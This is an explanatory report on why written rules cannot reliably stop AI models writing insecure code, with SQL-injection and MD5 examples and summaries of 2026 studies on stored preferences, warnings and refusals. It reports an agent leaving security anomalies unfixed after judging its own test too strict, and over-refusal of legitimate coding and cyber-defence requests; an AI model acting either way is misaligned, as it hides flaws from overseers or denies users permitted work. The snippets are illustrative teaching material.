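# Why written rules cannot reliably stop AI models from writing insecure code on request

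## What is insecure code, and what does it mean to ask for it?

A coding assistant passes a plain-language request to a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text and source code, and returns software. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts these assistants into six levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the assistant suggests the next few words in an editor, and a programmer accepts or rejects them. Near the top, an *agent* plans, writes, tests and submits a change, and a person sees only the result. In "vibe coding", people describe what they want in plain language and leave much of the writing to the model.

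People depend more on a model to write safe code when they read less of that code themselves. An obvious precaution is a written rule against producing insecure code, but users also give the model instructions. They can ask for insecure code outright, or request something that amounts to it without realizing. A few lines of Python show what such a request involves.

### A login query in two versions

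A login page takes a name and a password from a visitor, and the program behind it checks whether they match a stored account. It does so with a query in SQL, the standard language for talking to databases. One way to build the query is to join strings:

```python
query = ("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name
         + "' AND pw_hash = '" + pw_hash + "'")
cursor.execute(query)
```

The parameterised version sends the command and the visitor's input separately, with question marks as placeholders:

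```python
query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND pw_hash = ?"
cursor.execute(query, (name, pw_hash))
```

(A real login would fetch the stored hash, a scrambled form of the password, and compare it inside the program. The example folds the two steps together to keep a single weakness in view.)

Both versions let legitimate users log in. But the joined version sends the database a single string that doesn't mark where the programmer's text ends and the visitor's begins. The database runs any SQL in the visitor's input as part of the command, so a visitor can change the condition and log in without the password.

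This is SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the standard catalogue entry for it, lists the bypassed login, data theft and data alteration among the consequences, and recommends parameterised queries as a remedy. The entry also mentions the surname O'Reilly, whose apostrophe has a meaning in SQL. In the joined version, that name breaks the query even without an attacker. Most names have no apostrophe, so a programmer who tries the page a few times will see nothing wrong.

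MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of numbered weakness types. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a *weakness* as a condition in software or hardware that can, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. *Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *vulnerability* as a flaw in code that an attacker could exploit. The joined query is always a weakness. It is also a vulnerability on a public login page, where an attacker could exploit it, but not in a script that only its author runs, on input that only the author types.

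OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a CWE number identifies a type of flaw, while a CVE number identifies one publicly known vulnerability in one product. Researchers often build their tests from CVEs and sort the results by CWE. They use "insecure code", as this report does, to mean code that works but contains a weakness an attacker could exploit.

### Three ways to ask for the joined query

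"Write a Python function that checks a name and password against the users table" is a *silent request* because it mentions no security requirement, and either the insecure or the parameterised version of the query would satisfy it. A rule against insecure code therefore takes nothing away from this user.

"Join the strings, keep it simple" is an *explicit insecure request* because the wording specifies the insecure method. The user may be a beginner following an old tutorial who has never heard of injection. Here the rule and the request do conflict. The model can comply, decline, or provide the parameterised version with a one-line explanation, which is probably what this user would want.

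Someone else may type the same words knowing what the joined query does. An instructor might need it for a training exercise, or an engineer might need a known flaw to test whether a scanner catches it. The parameterised version is useless to them because it lacks the weakness they need. A third person might want to hide a flaw in an employer's product. The wording need not reveal which of these people is asking, or whether the user sees the risk.

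None of them is asking for an attack tool, a program for breaking into somebody's system. The joined query instead leaves the system that contains it open to attack. Researchers test secure coding and attack ability separately. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes its own test of whether agents write secure code from CyberGym and ExploitGym, which test whether an agent can reproduce a vulnerability or write an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of one. A model's record of refusing requests for attack tools is therefore poor evidence about how it will respond to "join the strings".

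### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard can act on the text the model reads, on the model itself, or on the code the model writes.

Written rules are appealing largely because anyone can write one in a minute and it takes effect at once. A rule can go in a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model's provider, or the operator of a product built on the model, places before the user's messages. It can also go in a *rules file*, a text file in a software project, such as AGENTS.md, that a coding assistant reads as standing instructions. Jha and colleagues describe how the assistant combines such files with the user's request, relevant source code and error messages into one block of text, the model's context. So the rule "never build SQL by joining strings" and the request "join the strings, keep it simple" both reach the model as text in its context.

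A model consists of *weights*, numbers set during training that determine how it responds to text. *Refusal training* changes the weights so that the model declines some requests or answers them in a safer form. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) describes two related measures: developers remove known insecure patterns from the training data, and they use human ratings of generated code to steer a model away from bad coding practices. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) notes that such training requires access to the model's internals, which a company that only sends requests to another firm's model does not have.

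An *output check* is any test applied to the code after the model writes it and before anyone accepts it. *Static analysis*, the common kind that takes the least effort, uses a tool to look for weaknesses without running the code, and it can flag the joined query. Other checks involve running the program, attacking it, or having a human or a second model review it.

A check is effective only if something acts on its result. Agents routinely test their own work and read the reports, but a model can respond to a report without fixing the problem. Wu and colleagues found that when the agent Kimi K3's own tests turned up security anomalies, it left them unfixed, reasoning that the test was too strict. An *enforcement gate* is a check outside the model that blocks code or actions and that neither the model nor its instructions can override. For example, a server might accept no change to a project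 while a CWE-89 alarm is open. After reviewing 142 primary studies, Jha and colleagues concluded that most proposed defences rely on the model's judgement, and they list enforceable limits on an agent's authority as an open problem.

### How studies measure security

The natural measure is the share of a model's programs that are secure, but on its own it misleads. As Wu and colleagues point out, an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test. Careful studies therefore count a success only when a program both works and is secure. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, who ran 32 models on 119 small programming tasks, report the difference between two shares:

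*gap = share of programs that work − share that work and are secure*

Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, wrote working code in 94% of single attempts, and its gap was 28 percentage points. This means that 28% of all its attempts, or about 30% of its working programs, ran correctly but failed the security test. Both percentages are valid, and studies differ in which one they put in the abstract.

For explicit requests, another measure is the *refusal rate*, the share that a model declines. A model that declines everything scores perfectly, so the refusal rate means little without the *over-refusal rate*, the share of legitimate requests that the model declines because they resemble forbidden ones. Wu and colleagues encountered over-refusal without setting out to measure it. Their tasks ask only for ordinary functionality, yet some of Claude Fable 5's attempts failed because of a content-safety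 rejection. The refusal rate also misses cases in which a model avoids writing insecure code without refusing, such as by answering "join the strings" with a parameterised query.

Two further measures, precision and recall, describe how accurate a checker is. Suppose that 40 of 100 programs are insecure, and that a static analyser flags 30 programs, 24 of which are insecure. Its *precision*, the share of flagged programs that are insecure, is 24 out of 30, or 80%. When precision is low, programmers waste time on false alarms. The analyser's *recall*, the share of insecure programs that it flags, is 24 out of 40, or 60%. Insecure code gets through when recall is low.

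All these figures depend on an *oracle*, the researchers' term for whatever decides which programs are insecure. It may be a static analyser, a human expert, another language model, or an attack run against the finished program. Their results differ a good deal. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an older test of code from GitHub Copilot, an early assistant, in which the analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%.

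*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared static analysis with real exploits on 28,984 working programs and got conflicting results for 36.8% of them. Measured against the exploits, static analysis had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.60. These figures imply that the exploits succeeded against roughly three quarters of the programs while static analysis flagged about half, so the measured rate of insecure code would differ by more than 20 percentage points depending on the method used.

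Exploits have limits as oracles too, because each one tests for a particular weakness, and its failure does not rule out others. Human judgement is not reliable either. Two experts who labelled 50 programs for Lunghi and colleagues agreed on only 66% of them.

The oracle must also be independent of the safeguard under test. Lunghi and colleagues compared several methods that use an analyser's alarms to guide a model's code. On a benchmark that suits such analysers, the share of programs that worked and raised no alarms rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. A separate oracle confirmed a significant gain in security in only 2 of them. Grading the code with the same analyser that guided the model would have shown success in all 12.

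The comparison by Morkonda and colleagues shows how much of this a single percentage can obscure. They gave 81 Python prompts to seven assistants and collected 567 snippets. Most of the prompts were silent requests, though those about storing passwords mentioned hashing. The researchers counted 995 flaws, and 73% to 90% of snippets had at least one, depending on the assistant. The assistants date from 2024 and included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, so the results describe models that are now several generations old.

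That study used CodeQL to judge six weakness types. For the other six, including SQL injection, CodeQL's queries found nothing, so the researchers used GPT-4o, which was itself one of the seven assistants under test. GPT-4o identified all 51 cases of SQL injection. In describing those cases, the researchers fault some snippets that did use parameterised queries for lacking further input validation. The safe version of the login query might also fail that standard. About a quarter of the 995 flaws are web applications with debug mode switched on, which is dangerous on a public server but normal on a developer's own machine.

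The benchmark by Wu and colleagues gives a better-supported figure for current models. Its 450 tasks are derived from 150 real vulnerabilities, and each describes only what the software should do. Functional tests check whether the code works, and security tests replay an attack against the running program. Both sets of tests are hidden from the agent. Six frontier agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for 16.4% to 25.1%.

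One of the failures would have been hard for a user to notice. Kimi K3 had to write a service that imports files from an archive. It wrote its own tests, found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it read the uploaded files with a library's default loader instead of the safe one, which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used.

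Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects, and every task sits at a spot where a real flaw once occurred, so these rates should not be read as the odds for an everyday request. Santos de Moura and colleagues also used silent requests and an oracle that runs the code, but they tested short, self-contained functions. On those, the newest flagship models produced working but insecure programs in 13% to 28% of single attempts.

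## What do models do when a user asks for insecure code?

A model told to "join the strings, keep it simple" when writing a database query can respond in four ways. It can return the joined query without comment, or return it with a warning in the code or the surrounding text. It can also substitute a parameterised query or refuse to write a query.

The best response depends on who is asking. Silently substituting secure code would do the beginner no harm, but for the instructor it is worse than a refusal, because the instructor may hand the code to students before noticing that the flaw is missing. Providing the insecure query with a warning serves the instructor well, but it serves the beginner only if they read the warning and act on it.

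Researchers have to read the replies as well as test the code to tell the four responses apart, because a count of insecure programs doesn't separate silent compliance from compliance with a warning.

### When the user states an insecure preference

For a 2026 experiment on insecure coding preferences, researchers took 100 Python tasks from SALLM, a test set that covers 45 CWE types, and wrote a matching preference for each. In one, the user prefers SHA-1, an outdated hash function, "for ease of debugging". This is an explicit request for insecure code, but it is mild because it is phrased as a preference and gives an innocent reason.

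Each system attempted every task three times, which gave 300 programs per condition. The researchers used test cases to identify the insecure programs. Two of the researchers then read the replies that contained insecure code and recorded a warning if a comment, the function's documentation or the accompanying explanation identified a specific security risk.

They did this for ChatGPT and Gemini, putting the preference in the user's prompt, the system prompt, or the product's long-term memory, which stores notes about a user for later conversations. The system-prompt runs used the companies' APIs and had their own baseline. In the table, the last column for each product is calculated from the other two and gives the share of all 300 programs that were insecure and came without a warning.

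| Where the preference stood | ChatGPT: insecure | Of those, warned | Insecure, no warning | Gemini: insecure | Of those, warned | Insecure, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 53.0% | 22.0% | 41% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 47% |
| User's prompt | 61.3% | 67.4% | 20% | 62.0% | 57.5% | 26% |
| Memory | 64.0% | 27.6% | 46% | 70.3% | 15.2% | 60% |
| Nowhere (system-prompt baseline) | 50.3% | 21.2% | 40% | 54.3% | 25.2% | 41% |
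| System prompt | 57.7% | 39.9% | 35% | 62.3% | 42.2% | 36% |

When the user asked for the insecure method, both products wrote somewhat more insecure code but warned about it far more often, so the share of programs that were insecure without a warning roughly halved. Apparently, the products are more likely to comment on SHA-1 when the prompt mentions it, whereas a user who names no method tends to get the weakness without the comment.

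When users stated a preference, ChatGPT complied silently in about 20% of its replies and complied with a warning in 41%. The remaining 39% passed the security tests. Those replies include any substitutions and refusals, and programs that passed for some other reason, but the published rates do not separate them.

The increases in insecure code are less certain than the increases in warnings. If the 300 programs are independent, each difference in the insecure share has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so Gemini's rise of 7.0 points could be chance. But the share rose for both products in all three placements, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The warning rates rose by more than 40 points, far more than that margin.

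The results also describe the products at a particular time. According to the paper's references, the researchers accessed Qwen and Grok, two other products in the experiment, in April 2026, and companies change the model behind a product without changing its name. Jha and colleagues recommend re-testing security-critical tasks whenever the model changes, because an update can make a previously safe workflow unsafe.

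### The same preference, stored in memory

Models wrote the most insecure code, and added few extra warnings, when a preference was stored in memory. In one task, the prompt told Gemini to load a configuration with pickle, a Python format that can run code hidden in the data it loads. Gemini wrote the insecure code with or without a stored preference for pickle, but it explained the danger only when there was no stored preference.

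Users had little chance to notice that a stored preference was the cause. ChatGPT mentioned the preference in 2.3% of its replies and Gemini in 10.3%, compared with more than half for both when the same words were in the user's prompt. The products may treat a stored preference as settled, but neither company discloses enough about its system to check. In one of the few ChatGPT replies that did mention a stored preference, the preference was for comparing signatures with Python's ordinary equality operator, which can leak information through timing. ChatGPT acknowledged the preference in a comment but used the safe comparison function instead.

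Stored preferences were also hard to remove. When the researchers told ChatGPT and Gemini to remember a different insecure method, or a vaguer version of the original preference, both kept the old entry and added the new one. When told the opposite of the original preference ("I prefer not to use SHA-1"), ChatGPT replaced the entry. Gemini kept both entries, but its code returned to roughly its original level of security. In ChatGPT, storing up to 14 harmless preferences about naming and formatting alongside the insecure one did not weaken its effect.

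The researchers also selected tasks whose code had gone from secure to insecure because of a stored preference, 17 for ChatGPT and 14 for Gemini, and reworded each one three ways. Every reworded task still produced at least one insecure program in three attempts. A user who once asked for a shortcut while debugging can therefore keep getting it in later work, even when the new request is worded differently.

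One remedy the researchers tried was to have a language model screen each preference before the product stored it. The screen caught every insecure preference they gave it, 29 for ChatGPT and 28 for Gemini. Those samples contained no harmless preferences, so the result leaves open how many of them the screen would block by mistake. (They also tried adding a request for secure code, which undid part of the damage.)

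### Why the rise looks small

The share of insecure programs rose by only 7 or 8 points when users asked outright for the insecure method, which seems small. This is partly because more than half the programs were already insecure before anyone stated a preference. For ChatGPT, the share could have risen by at most 47 points, and it rose by 8.3.

Some of that high baseline comes from the tasks, since several of them, including the pickle task, call for a risky method in their wording. Another asks for code that turns text from a web request into a Python dictionary by "evaluating" it. That wording already invites `eval`, a function that runs whatever code the text contains, so a preference for `eval` adds little to the request.

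Stored preferences had more effect where the models' default choices were secure. With a stored preference, the number of CWE types in ChatGPT's code rose from 31 to 39, and in Gemini's from 31 to 37. Most of the new types involved encryption and the checking of certificates, which a program uses to confirm which server it is talking to. For one such task, ChatGPT normally chose SHA-256, a modern hash function, but switched to SHA-1 when the stored preference specified it.

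Results in other languages show how much a stored preference can change a model's share of insecure code when that share isn't already near its limit. The researchers stored preferences for 94 tasks in C, C++, Go and JavaScript from a second test set, CWEval. The table gives the insecure share without and with the stored preference. The Python figures in the table are higher than those above because they average the results for one, two and three attempts, and count a task as insecure if any attempt was insecure.

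| Language | ChatGPT | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 59.5% → 73.3% | 62.7% → 74.0% | 61.4% → 64.1% |
| C | 48.8% → 59.5% | 86.4% → 92.9% | 38.3% → 74.3% |
| C++ | 56.6% → 75.1% | 93.1% → 100.0% | 47.6% → 82.0% |
| Go | 52.0% → 81.9% | 76.0% → 86.0% | 48.5% → 98.8% |
| JavaScript | 49.3% → 75.4% | 82.6% → 88.4% | 59.4% → 91.3% |

Gemini rose 6.9 points in C++, which took it to the maximum. Qwen rose from about half to nearly the maximum in Go, and Grok rose about 40 points in both C and JavaScript. Limited room to rise can't explain every small increase, because Qwen could have risen nearly 39 points in Python but rose fewer than three.

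All the results in this second table come from stored preferences. The researchers tested preferences in the user's own prompt only in Python, where those preferences raised the insecure share less than stored ones did. They did not measure the effect of a direct request in Go or JavaScript, though it would be reasonable to expect large increases there too.

*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a test of cryptographic code, found similar results but involved less reading of the replies. It used 150 Python tasks, each written in several wordings that differed only in what they said about security. The neutral wording asked for production-ready code. The insecure wording added a plausible shortcut or bad advice, such as disabling certificate validation "for compatibility". Seven models answered each prompt five times, and GPT-4o checked the code for flaws.

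Across all seven models, 74.2% of programs had at least one flaw under the neutral wording and 76.9% under the insecure wording. The change varied by model. The rate rose from 68.8% to 77.1% for GPT-5.1, but fell from 85.7% to 77.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 73.6% to 65.3% for GPT-5.1 Codex. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed close to 90%.

The measure counts a program as flawed if it has any flaw, so the results don't establish that these models ignore insecure requests. A program that stores its key in the source code counts the same whether or not it also turns off certificate validation, so a model could follow the bad advice every time and hardly change the total. It is also unclear why two models did better when given bad advice. The advice may have prompted extra care, or the request for production-ready code may have led to longer programs with more places for a flaw.

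The oracle, GPT-4o, is another source of uncertainty. Its findings were accurate about 86% of the time in a human audit of 210 programs, and Manolov and colleagues acknowledge that it may share blind spots with the other OpenAI models it graded. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Refusals, and what is known about the newest models

Coding agents sometimes refuse to write insecure code. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) reproduces four refusals of direct requests for a particular weakness. In one, the agent declined because the user had asked it "to deliberately introduce a mass-assignment vulnerability", a flaw that lets outsiders change data fields they should not control. In another, the agent declined to remove a filter that kept internal data out of a web service's responses, and cited the CWE number for information disclosure.

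These agents recognised the weakness well enough to describe it, and they refused because the request looked like a deliberate attempt to plant it. The four examples were chosen for their variety, so they don't show how often agents refuse. In all four, the insecure purpose was also plain to the agent. A model has much less to object to when the user gives a harmless reason for a preference, as with SHA-1.

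Searches of one preprint server found no figures for how often any named model released in 2026 complies with, warns about or refuses explicit requests for insecure code. The searches did not cover system cards (the reports developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests), which may include such figures.

The recent literature covers requests other than those for insecure code. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) checked code by Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 against SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect customer data. The models rarely wrote actively insecure code under neutral prompts. None of their file-upload programs had what the paper calls the most common real defect in such programs, which is letting a visitor's chosen file name reach outside the intended folder.

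The count, however, depended on what the researchers searched for. They found some insecure constructions only when they rechecked the same files with a longer search list. The worst was in an upload service written by Claude Fable 5. It left an interactive debugging console open to visitors, who could have used it to run code on the server.

A low rate of insecure code under neutral prompts does not reliably predict a low rate under explicit requests. In the preference experiment, Qwen had the lowest baseline of the three products in the table for C, C++ and Go, but the largest increase in each language. Research on safer models often deliberately excludes such requests. *GoodVibe* (2026), for example, presents a method for training models to write secure code but treats the intentional generation of insecure code as out of scope.

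### When the insecure code comes from the user

Many users paste in code that already contains an insecure method and ask about something else. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) tested how often GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B warn users in that situation. These models are now several generations old, so the rates are of historical interest, but the test design is still useful.

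Researchers collected 300 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Each question contained Python or JavaScript code in which CodeQL had found a weakness, and none mentioned security. For half of the questions, another user had pointed out a security problem in a reply. For the rest, where nobody had, the researchers renamed variables and restructured the code so that the models could not rely on having seen it in training.

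| Model | Warned, where people had raised security | Warned, where nobody had |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 17% |
| Llama 3 70B | 28% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22% | 12% |

The drop between the columns suggests that the models recalled some of the warnings from the original discussion. It could also reflect harder examples, since the second half contained a wider variety of weaknesses.

A correct answer can leave a security weakness in place. In one example, a programmer asked why stray characters appeared at the end of web addresses in a file. The code also contained `verify=False`, which turns off certificate checks and lets someone on the network impersonate the website. All three models explained the stray characters correctly and offered a working fix, but none mentioned the disabled check.

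The models warned about some weaknesses more often than others. On average, they warned about sensitive data written to logs in 31% of cases and about passwords or keys left in the source code in about 30%. For several rarer types, including file paths that a visitor could manipulate, they gave at most one warning.

These older models often failed to warn users, but the warnings they did give were informative. On questions that people had also commented on, between 91% and 95% of the models' warnings gave the cause of the problem, compared with 82% of the human warnings.

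### What a warning achieves

A warning makes little difference to a user who already knows the risk. An engineer testing a security scanner can ignore it and use the flawed code, and an instructor may use it as teaching material. Neither has to persuade the model to write the code. But a person planning to hide a flaw in an employer's product gets the code just as easily, and can delete the comment containing the warning.

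A user who doesn't know the risk has more to gain, but the evidence on how such users respond is discouraging. Sajadi and colleagues also looked at 102 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations from 2023 that touched on software security. ChatGPT raised the subject first in 69 of them, and the user followed it up in 14 of those 69. In one, ChatGPT recommended prepared statements, which work like the parameterised query in the login example, and the user asked it to rewrite the code that way. Many of the other mentions were too general to act on, such as a reminder to keep security in mind. Some users may have taken the advice without replying, so more than 14 may have paid attention.

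A warning also leaves the user to fix the code after the program already runs. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), a participant asked GitHub Copilot to review some code for security. The reply included advice to replace the trust manager, the component that decides which certificates a program accepts, with a proper one before production use. That advice is useful to someone who knows what a trust manager is and remembers to replace it. This participant was unusual in asking about security. Only seven participants mentioned it in their prompts, five of them in wording copied from the task description, even though the researchers had told everyone that they would assess security.

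Habit can weaken the effect of even a clear warning. The engineers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) were about as confident in security-sensitive code as in routine code, and their tools gave no sign that the stakes differed. The paper recommends changing the workflow over adding warnings to it, for instance by running an automatic security review after the model writes the code. Jha and colleagues raise a related concern that prompts asking a user to approve an agent's actions protect only people who understand the prompts and don't approve everything out of habit.

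In an automated pipeline, an agent can submit a function while its explanation, including any warning, is left in a log that may go unread. A warning in a code comment stays with the code but doesn't change what the program does, so Manolov and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore comments when judging whether code was secure.

Pipelines also tend to take their preferences from standing text, such as rules files and system prompts. Jha and colleagues note that programmers often copy rules files between projects, so a line that recommends pickle for convenience can reach projects whose owners never chose it. In the preference experiment, about 40% of the insecure programs came with warnings when the preference was in the system prompt, well below the rate when the user typed the request. Even those warnings protect a pipeline only if a later step checks for them and stops the change.

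## Can a written rule say which code to forbid?

Somebody has to decide which code the rule "never write insecure code" covers before anyone can test whether a model obeys it. The instructor and the engineer in the login example have good reasons to want insecure code, and some well-known security projects consist mostly of code that this rule would forbid.

### Code that has to be insecure

OWASP, a web security non-profit, publishes WebGoat and Juice Shop, two deliberately insecure web applications in which students practise finding weaknesses. Anyone who adds a lesson on SQL injection to either one has to write a vulnerable query. NIST distributes Juliet, a large collection of small programs for testing static analysers, which pairs flawed code with corrected versions. Toolmakers need the flawed code to measure what share of flaws an analyser catches, and can use the corrected code to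 count its false alarms.

Ordinary development creates the same need. After fixing an injection bug, engineers often write a *regression test*, which repeats the input that triggered the bug and fails if the bug returns. To confirm that the test works, they may run it against a copy of the old, vulnerable function.

Local debugging is a little different. A developer who runs a web server on a laptop often gives it a self-signed certificate, one that no outside authority vouches for. Other programs then won't connect, and the quickest fix is to turn off certificate checking. But the developer only wants the connection to work, so a model could instead write code that trusts that one certificate, which would take the developer perhaps a minute longer.

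The lesson, the test suite and the old function have no such substitute, because the user needs the weakness itself. A strict rule therefore does the most harm to people who work on security.

### Facts outside the code

Some code is neither secure nor insecure until one knows what it is for:

```python
digest = hashlib.md5(value.encode()).hexdigest()
```

MD5, like SHA-1, is an outdated hash function. If `value` is a password, MD5 is a bad choice because it is so fast that someone who steals the database can test billions of guesses a second. That speed is an advantage when `value` is a web address and the program uses the hash as a cache key (a label for finding a stored copy of the page), and there is no secret to guess. Even then, MD5 could cause problems if strangers can supply the values, because researchers know how to construct two inputs with the same hash.

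A model can usually see more than one line of code, and a variable called `password` would show that the hash is used for security. Python also lets the programmer add `usedforsecurity=False` to the call to declare that the hash is not used for security, but Python does not check whether this is true.

Other facts may appear in no file at all. An administration page without a login is a convenience on a laptop, if only programs on the same machine can reach it. On the internet, it gives control of the application to anyone who finds it. Which of the two it is can depend on a firewall, on a setting at a cloud provider, or on a colleague's decision next month to put the prototype online. (Even questions that depend on the code alone can be out of reach, since no general procedure can decide how every program will behave.)

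The sender of the data can matter as well. Project CodeGuard, an open-source set of security rules from the network company Cisco, includes guidance on deserialisation, the step that turns received data back into a program's own objects. Bartlett's *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer* describes a task where an agent had to deserialise data from a web request. Without the rules, the agent used pickle. With them, it used JSON, a text format that cannot carry hidden code.

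JSON is the right choice for data from strangers. But the task did not specify the sender's format, and a JSON reader rejects pickled data. If another of the team's programs sent the data as pickle, the safer function would fail. Bartlett's comparison relies on static analysis, which would not detect that failure.

### Three drafts of the rule

Narrowing the rule removes some of these errors and introduces others.

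| Draft | Wrongly forbids | Wrongly permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Never write insecure code." | Juice Shop lessons, analyser test suites, old functions in regression tests | Any weakness the model fails to recognise |
| 2. "Never join strings into SQL, use MD5 or turn off certificate checks." | The same, if they involve these practices; MD5 cache keys; some safe queries | Passwords hashed once with SHA-256; administration pages without a login |
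| 3. "Never do these things in software that outsiders can reach, except for teaching or testing." | MD5 cache keys and some safe queries on public websites | A prototype that goes online later; anything whose author claims to be teaching |

The first draft leaves "insecure" undefined. If it means any weakness, the rule forbids building a database query by joining strings, even in a script that only its author runs. If it means a vulnerability, applying the rule requires information about where the code will run. The same model could apply either definition at different times without violating the rule's wording.

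Anyone can check whether code follows the second draft by searching for three practices, but the draft also forbids some safe code. The question-mark placeholders in a parameterised query can stand for values but not for the names of tables or columns, so a page that lets visitors sort a list by name or date often puts the column name into the query text. The safe way is to choose the name from a fixed list in the program, but this still builds the query by joining strings, which the draft forbids.

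The second draft also permits too much. A single round of SHA-256 is too fast for hashing passwords securely, and the French and German cybersecurity agencies list it alongside MD5 as an insecure method. Adding it to the rule would fix that. A missing login check is harder to cover because the fault is code the programmer left out, which gives the rule no construction to ban.

A security engineer would probably prefer the third draft. It is also the hardest for a model to apply, because "software that outsiders can reach" and "for teaching" both depend on facts the model may not have.

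### What published rules look like

Real rules files mix absolute and conditional rules. The Open Source Security Foundation's guide to instructing coding assistants (OpenSSF, 2025) includes a long sample text for teams to copy from. One line begins "Never suggest turning off security features" and gives XML entity security and type checking during deserialisation as examples. Certificate checking is also a security feature, so a literal reading rules out the quick fix for the self-signed certificate.

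Other lines leave room for exceptions. The sample forbids Python's `eval` and `exec` on user input but not elsewhere. That condition works fairly well, because a model can often tell from the code where a piece of text came from. The Rust language prevents most memory errors, but its `unsafe` blocks lift some of those protections. The sample's rule is to avoid these blocks "unless absolutely necessary", and the model decides what is necessary. It must justify the choice in writing, though, which gives a human reviewer something to check.

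A model may lack the knowledge to follow at least one line, which forbids dependencies (outside packages that a program relies on) that "may be malicious or hallucinated". A model has no built-in list of real packages, so it would need to look up a package name to check that it hadn't invented it.

The sample makes no exception for teaching material or test suites. Instead, OpenSSF tells teams to copy only the parts that apply to their project. It warns that irrelevant rules make an assistant more likely to produce superfluous or incorrect code as it guards against attacks that cannot happen. Balter and Wheeler (2025) wrote in the guide's announcement, *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*, that the models behind these assistants "don't truly understand context", so the person who picks the rules has to supply it.

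Companies that publish free rules disagree about how general they should be. Secure Code Warrior, which trains programmers in security, gives "In this project, we never concatenate SQL strings" as an example of a rule. According to Help Net Security's *Free AI coding security rules now available on GitHub*, the company left out guidance for particular languages and frameworks so that its rules would suit many environments, and it expects teams to adapt them. Wiz, a cloud-security company, recommends fitting each rule to a scope such as one programming language, and thinks the best rules files are written for the organisation that uses them. A general rule is easier to share, but each new project may contain a case that the rule's writer did not foresee.

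In the Project CodeGuard setup that Bartlett tested, the agent could look up 22 rules by topic and was told to check for relevant ones before writing code. This keeps rules about web pages out of tasks unrelated to the web, but it relies on the model to identify which rules are relevant.

### How much providers leave to the user

Teams write rules files for their own projects, while model providers publish documents that describe how a model should behave for everyone who uses it. One of these is the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). Under its October 2025 version, a model may push back politely when a request runs against the user's interests, "while remaining respectful of the user's final decisions". If the user's intent is unclear, the model should assume good intentions, and it should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Once a user reveals an illicit purpose, the model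 should decline, even if it would have given the same help in another context.

Under these passages, a model told to "join the strings, keep it simple" should probably write the joined query with a warning, but refuse if the user adds that the query is meant to let them back into the system after they leave the company. The model may still ask which version of the query the user needs, since the Model Spec encourages clarifying questions.

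In a related example from the document, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but someone has tampered with the page and added a step that disables two-factor authentication. In the response that OpenAI marks as correct, the assistant points out that this step contradicts normal practice and asks the user to confirm it. Under an absolute rule against weakening security, the assistant would have no reason to ask, because it would have to refuse whatever the user answered.

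OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then. Its *Model Release Notes* for 18 August 2026 list changes about teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities, along with some small edits, but do not mention code.

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's corresponding document for its Claude models, gives the example of a user who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug the user's way. It should also point out other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them. Like OpenAI's text, this favours writing the requested code with a warning over refusing or silently substituting safer code.

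However, Anthropic extends the user's right to decide only to matters "within their own life and purview", and it asks Claude to consider the interests of people outside the conversation. A script that runs only on the user's computer clearly falls within that limit. It is less clear whether a public login page does, because the accounts it protects belong to other people, who have not agreed to the risk.

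Under the same document, operators may set stricter limits on what Claude does for users, and Claude should generally comply if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. "Never write insecure code" would easily meet that standard. Operators must also agree to Anthropic's usage policies, which makes them responsible for appropriate use on their platforms. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents describe.

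### An exception for teaching

An exception for education would let the model help people who write lessons for WebGoat, but it would depend on a purpose that the model cannot verify. An instructor and an employee who wants to sabotage a product can both type "write an injectable login query for my class". If the model accepts this purpose from both, anyone can qualify for the exception by mentioning a class, and if it accepts it from neither, the exception does not help the instructor.

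OpenAI accepts the first of these errors in a comparable case. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a model should refuse to give tips for shoplifting but should describe common methods to a shopkeeper who wants to prevent it. OpenAI concedes that a thief could misuse the answer, but treats that as misconduct by the user, which it handles through its usage policies. PurpCode, a method for training safer coding models, instead forbids insecure examples even for teaching.

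Models may also distrust a stated purpose when no written rule tells them to. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The event is authorised and every request served the defence, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake, along with any answer too vague to act on.

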